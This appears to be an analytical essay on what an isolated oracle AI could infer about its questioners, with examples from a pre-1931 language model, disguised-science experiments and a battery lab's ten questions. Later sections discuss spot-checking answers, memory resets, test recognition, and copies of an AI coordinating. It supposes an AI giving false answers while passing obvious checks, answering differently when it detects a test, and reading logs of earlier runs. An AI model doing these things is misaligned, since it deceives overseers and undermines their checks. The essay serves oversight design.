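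In Yudkowsky's defence, he only claims that the AI would be considering general relativity among other theories. Its equations are short, so a reasoner that tried short theories first would eventually reach them. But by then it would also have found many other theories that fit the video just as well, so it would have no good reason to rely on general relativity.

An isolated AI would also be limited by its computing power. Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. This would take infinite computing power, so a real AI has to choose which hypotheses to try, and may never try the right one. Encrypted questions are an extreme case, since they can contain all the information and still be unreadable in practice.

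*Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) tested how far people with ordinary brains and computers could get by asking readers of LessWrong, an online forum, to explain a binary file that came with no description. They solved it in two days. A short program had generated the file's 2,095 numbers, about 134,000 bits, from three starting values. The numbers were in a standard computer format, which gave the solvers a big advantage.

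Even this file, which was about nothing but arithmetic, contained a clue that its author counts in base ten. The starting values were 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. One reader wrote the first numbers in the file as fractions and noticed that the only prime factors of their denominators were 2 and 5, the prime factors of ten. Someone with eight fingers would probably have chosen numbers that look round in base eight.

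Working out why someone sent a message is harder. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message as part of an art project. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days, but a father and daughter took a year to decode it into a picture of five amino acids. Green Bank Observatory's *When aliens call who will answer the phone* reports that the message's meaning is still open. The artist wanted people to interpret it in different ways, so perhaps there is no right answer. But the decoders needed a year just to find out what the picture showed, even though they shared a planet, a chemistry and a computing industry with the senders.

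In Yudkowsky's story, the humans' conclusion about the aliens' intelligence is shaky for a similar reason. Stupid aliens might start with the word "rock", but so might clever aliens who were being careful, or who had to follow a rule that all lessons start with "rock". To apply Bayes' rule, the humans would need to know how often each kind of alien starts this way, and they have never met any other aliens.

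### What the AI knows beforehand

A question is much better evidence about the person asking it than a falling apple is about relativity, because people choose their questions to suit their needs. But an AI can use this evidence only if it knows something about people.

If developers raised an AI entirely inside a simulated world, without any human data, and its first message from outside was "How much paracetamol can a two-year-old have?", it would see only a string of symbols. It might notice that some symbols are more common than others, and with enough messages it might work out some grammar. But it would have no way of knowing that paracetamol is a medicine, let alone that parents often ask about it. Before it could answer, the developers would have to teach it about language, medicine and children, so it would already know something about people.

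An AI in this position would learn faster if it could experiment. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes putting AI models in five invented worlds with unfamiliar laws of nature. Each world had about five hidden rules, and the models could investigate them with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. An oracle AI has no instruments, so the closest it can come to an experiment is to give an answer and see what people ask next.

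Today's language models, at the other extreme, have learned about parents, nurses, laboratories and safety tests from human writing, so a question adds mainly local facts: who is asking, when, why, and whether it is a test. If someone isolated one of these models tomorrow, the conclusion of the four-step argument would be true of it, but mostly because of its training. The questions would still matter, because the model would need these local facts to tailor an answer to someone or recognise a test.

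### A model that stops at 1930

Some models fall between these extremes because their training text ends at a certain date. That text contains a lot about people but, ideally, nothing about what happened later. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931.

One question put to the AI was who was president of the United States in 1936 and what his most significant legislation was. Someone who had heard no news since 1930 could learn several things from this question. The year is at least 1936, and probably later, because the asker uses the past tense. The United States still exists and still has presidents, and the one in 1936 was a man who signed important laws.

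To measure how unexpected later events were to talkie, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how improbable each text was under the model, in bits per byte. The figure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. So a question that mentions such an event contains information that is new to the model. But a model can assign a low probability to a sentence without concluding anything from it, and the experiment didn't test whether talkie would infer from a question that it was no longer 1930.

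Some evidence suggests that such models can use knowledge from after their training period when it appears in a prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved only very simple problems. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus to a minus.

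This makes it hard to test whether a model could have made a discovery on its own. Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier, is too recent to be in talkie's training text. An experimenter could ask talkie, "How could an office copy a letter quickly?", which describes little more than the aim. If the experimenter instead asks how to copy a letter with light and static electricity, the question already contains much of the invention. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on what people knew in 1911 could discover general relativity. The result would depend heavily on how much the experimenter's question revealed.

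Questioners can reveal less by removing technical terms. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their fields, so that models couldn't simply recall the answers. Such a puzzle still suggests that somebody expects it to have a solution.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha disguised a question more thoroughly. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun, a planet like Mars and a star like Polaris, removed the labels, and gave the numbers to ChatGPT as data from a "nanocircuit" experiment. He wanted to see whether it would rediscover Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. In the reasoning that Panchekha quotes, the model never mentions planets. After 67 minutes, it had described the data using circles but had not found elliptical orbits. A newer model might well do better.

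The disguise seems to have hidden the subject, but the request revealed other things. Panchekha presented the task as a challenge, described the pattern as extremely simple and "almost geometrical", and mentioned that a recent paper had explained it. An attentive answerer could infer that someone already had the answer, which makes the question a test, and that any complicated solution was probably wrong. Panchekha allows that he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the measurements came from a sphere, but his overall impression is that it was solvable and beyond this model.

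### Ten questions from a laboratory

Suppose an isolated AI knows as much about people as today's models do, and a laboratory's staff send it these ten questions. Solid-state batteries have a solid *electrolyte*, the material between the two electrodes, where most batteries have a liquid.

| | Question | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which coatings stop lithium whiskers growing through a solid electrolyte? | The staff work on solid-state batteries and know a common way they fail |
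| 2 | Do sulphide electrolytes give off toxic gas above 60 °C? | They use sulphides, or might, and safety worries them |
| 3 | Why would a cell lose 8% of its capacity between charge 200 and charge 230? | One of their cells has probably done this |
| 4 | Could a faulty charger cause the same loss? | They hope there is nothing wrong with the cell |
| 5 | How can we simulate 1,000 charges within six weeks? | They have a target and a deadline |
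| 6 | Which cheaper element could replace germanium in the electrolyte? | Their recipe contains germanium, and cost is a problem |
| 7 | What tests must a battery pass before it can fly on a passenger plane? | They may have a customer in aviation, or just samples to send |
| 8 | How should we explain a disappointing result to investors? | They need outside money and have, or fear, bad news |
| 9 | What is 17 × 23? | They could work this out themselves, so it is probably a check |
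| 10 | Would you tell us if one of your earlier answers was wrong? | They don't fully trust the AI |

Together, the questions suggest that a promising battery cell failed after about 230 charges, and that the staff have six weeks to show investors that the design can last for 1,000. Nobody has stated this, and it could be wrong, because a lecturer writing a case study could have sent the same ten questions.

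Suppose the staff wrote their list a year ago, before any cell had failed, and they send all ten questions in the same order every month. The third question would be more general, perhaps "What makes a cell suddenly lose capacity?", because nobody could have known about the 8%. The fifth would not mention six weeks. The first time the list arrived, the AI would learn what the staff worked on, knew and worried about when they wrote it. If the AI remembered the list, it would learn nothing from the second delivery, because it could have predicted every word. But the staff could no longer ask about the cell that failed, which they most want to understand.

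One compromise between these two arrangements is to let the staff pick one question from the fixed list whenever they need it. Their choice then reveals at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on average. Fixing the order also matters, because ten questions can go in 3,628,800 different orders, so the order alone could reveal up to 21.8 bits. A real order would reveal much less, but people do tend to ask about their most urgent problem first.

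The ninth question is a poor check because it looks like a check. An AI could get all the arithmetic right and still mislead the staff about batteries. This would be harder if the staff chose at random which answers to check. For example, they could roll a ten-sided die after each answer arrives and investigate the answer thoroughly if they roll a one. The wording of a question then can't reveal whether they will check the answer, because they haven't decided when they ask it.

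With this method, the staff would have a 90% chance of catching an AI at least once if it gave 22 false answers, since 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. But they would have only a 10% chance of catching a single false answer, which might be the one that matters. They must also be able to check any answer the die selects. If they can't check the hardest ones, the AI may be able to work out from the questions which answers those are.

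### What each precaution hides

The staff could ask only narrow technical questions. For example, they might send a list of atoms and ask for the lowest-energy arrangement, without describing the failed cell. This would hide their deadline, their investors and most of their writing style. But the list would still include germanium, just as the modulus in the disguised arithmetic could show whose encryption key an asker was interested in. The staff also couldn't get help with problems they can't put in this form, such as what to tell the investors.

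Erasing the AI's memory after every question would stop it from combining clues. It could still learn from the fifth question that somebody has six weeks, and from the third that a cell has probably failed, but it wouldn't know that the same people had asked both. The fourth question refers to "the same loss", so the staff would have to describe the loss again. If they pasted the same background into every message, they would restore most of what the reset erased.

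A reset also has to cover everything the AI can read. In early runs of ARIA's experiment, some AI models looked through logs of previous attempts when these were visible. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another and restricted what the models could remember. A company could also undo its own resets by training the next version of its AI on records of people's questions.

A fixed list of questions can't reveal anything that happened after it was written. If the staff also published the list beforehand, outsiders could see whether anyone had added a question for their own benefit. But if the list is on the web, a company may train its models on it, as with published benchmarks. An AI that recognised the list would know which situation it was in. The staff could avoid this by publishing the list only after training had finished.

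Homomorphic encryption hides questions and answers from anyone with access to the computer, but it doesn't stop an AI from responding to what a question reveals, because the AI is itself the program that the computer runs. The encrypted calculation takes far more computing time, but it follows the same steps as the ordinary one and gives the same answer once the asker decrypts it. If an AI would answer more carefully when a question looks like a test, it will do so under encryption too.

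Disguising a question with random numbers hides it from the AI itself, but this doesn't work for questions in ordinary language. Schemes that use several answerers have a further problem if the answerers are copies of one AI, because the copies might settle on a common plan without communicating. Only some of the schemes account for this.

### What isolation still achieves

Isolation still limits what an AI can do, however much it knows about the people asking. It also cuts the AI off from the records it would need to name them. The AI agents that identified people from the AOL searches could search the web for someone who matched the clues. An isolated AI might conclude that only one laboratory fits the ten questions and still not know its name, unless that laboratory appeared in its training data.

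The AI would also struggle to correct its mistakes. If it wrongly took the lecturer for a battery company, nothing in a fixed list of questions would correct it. If the staff chose each question after reading the last answer, the AI would get some feedback, because people who ask the same thing again in different words were probably not satisfied with the first answer.

Isolation can make people easier to identify because the AI has fewer users to tell apart. A public chatbot with a million users needs about 20 bits of information to single one out, but an isolated AI with 50 users needs only about 5.6. After a few dozen questions, it might be able to tell the engineer who worries about toxic gas from the manager who worries about money, even without learning their names.
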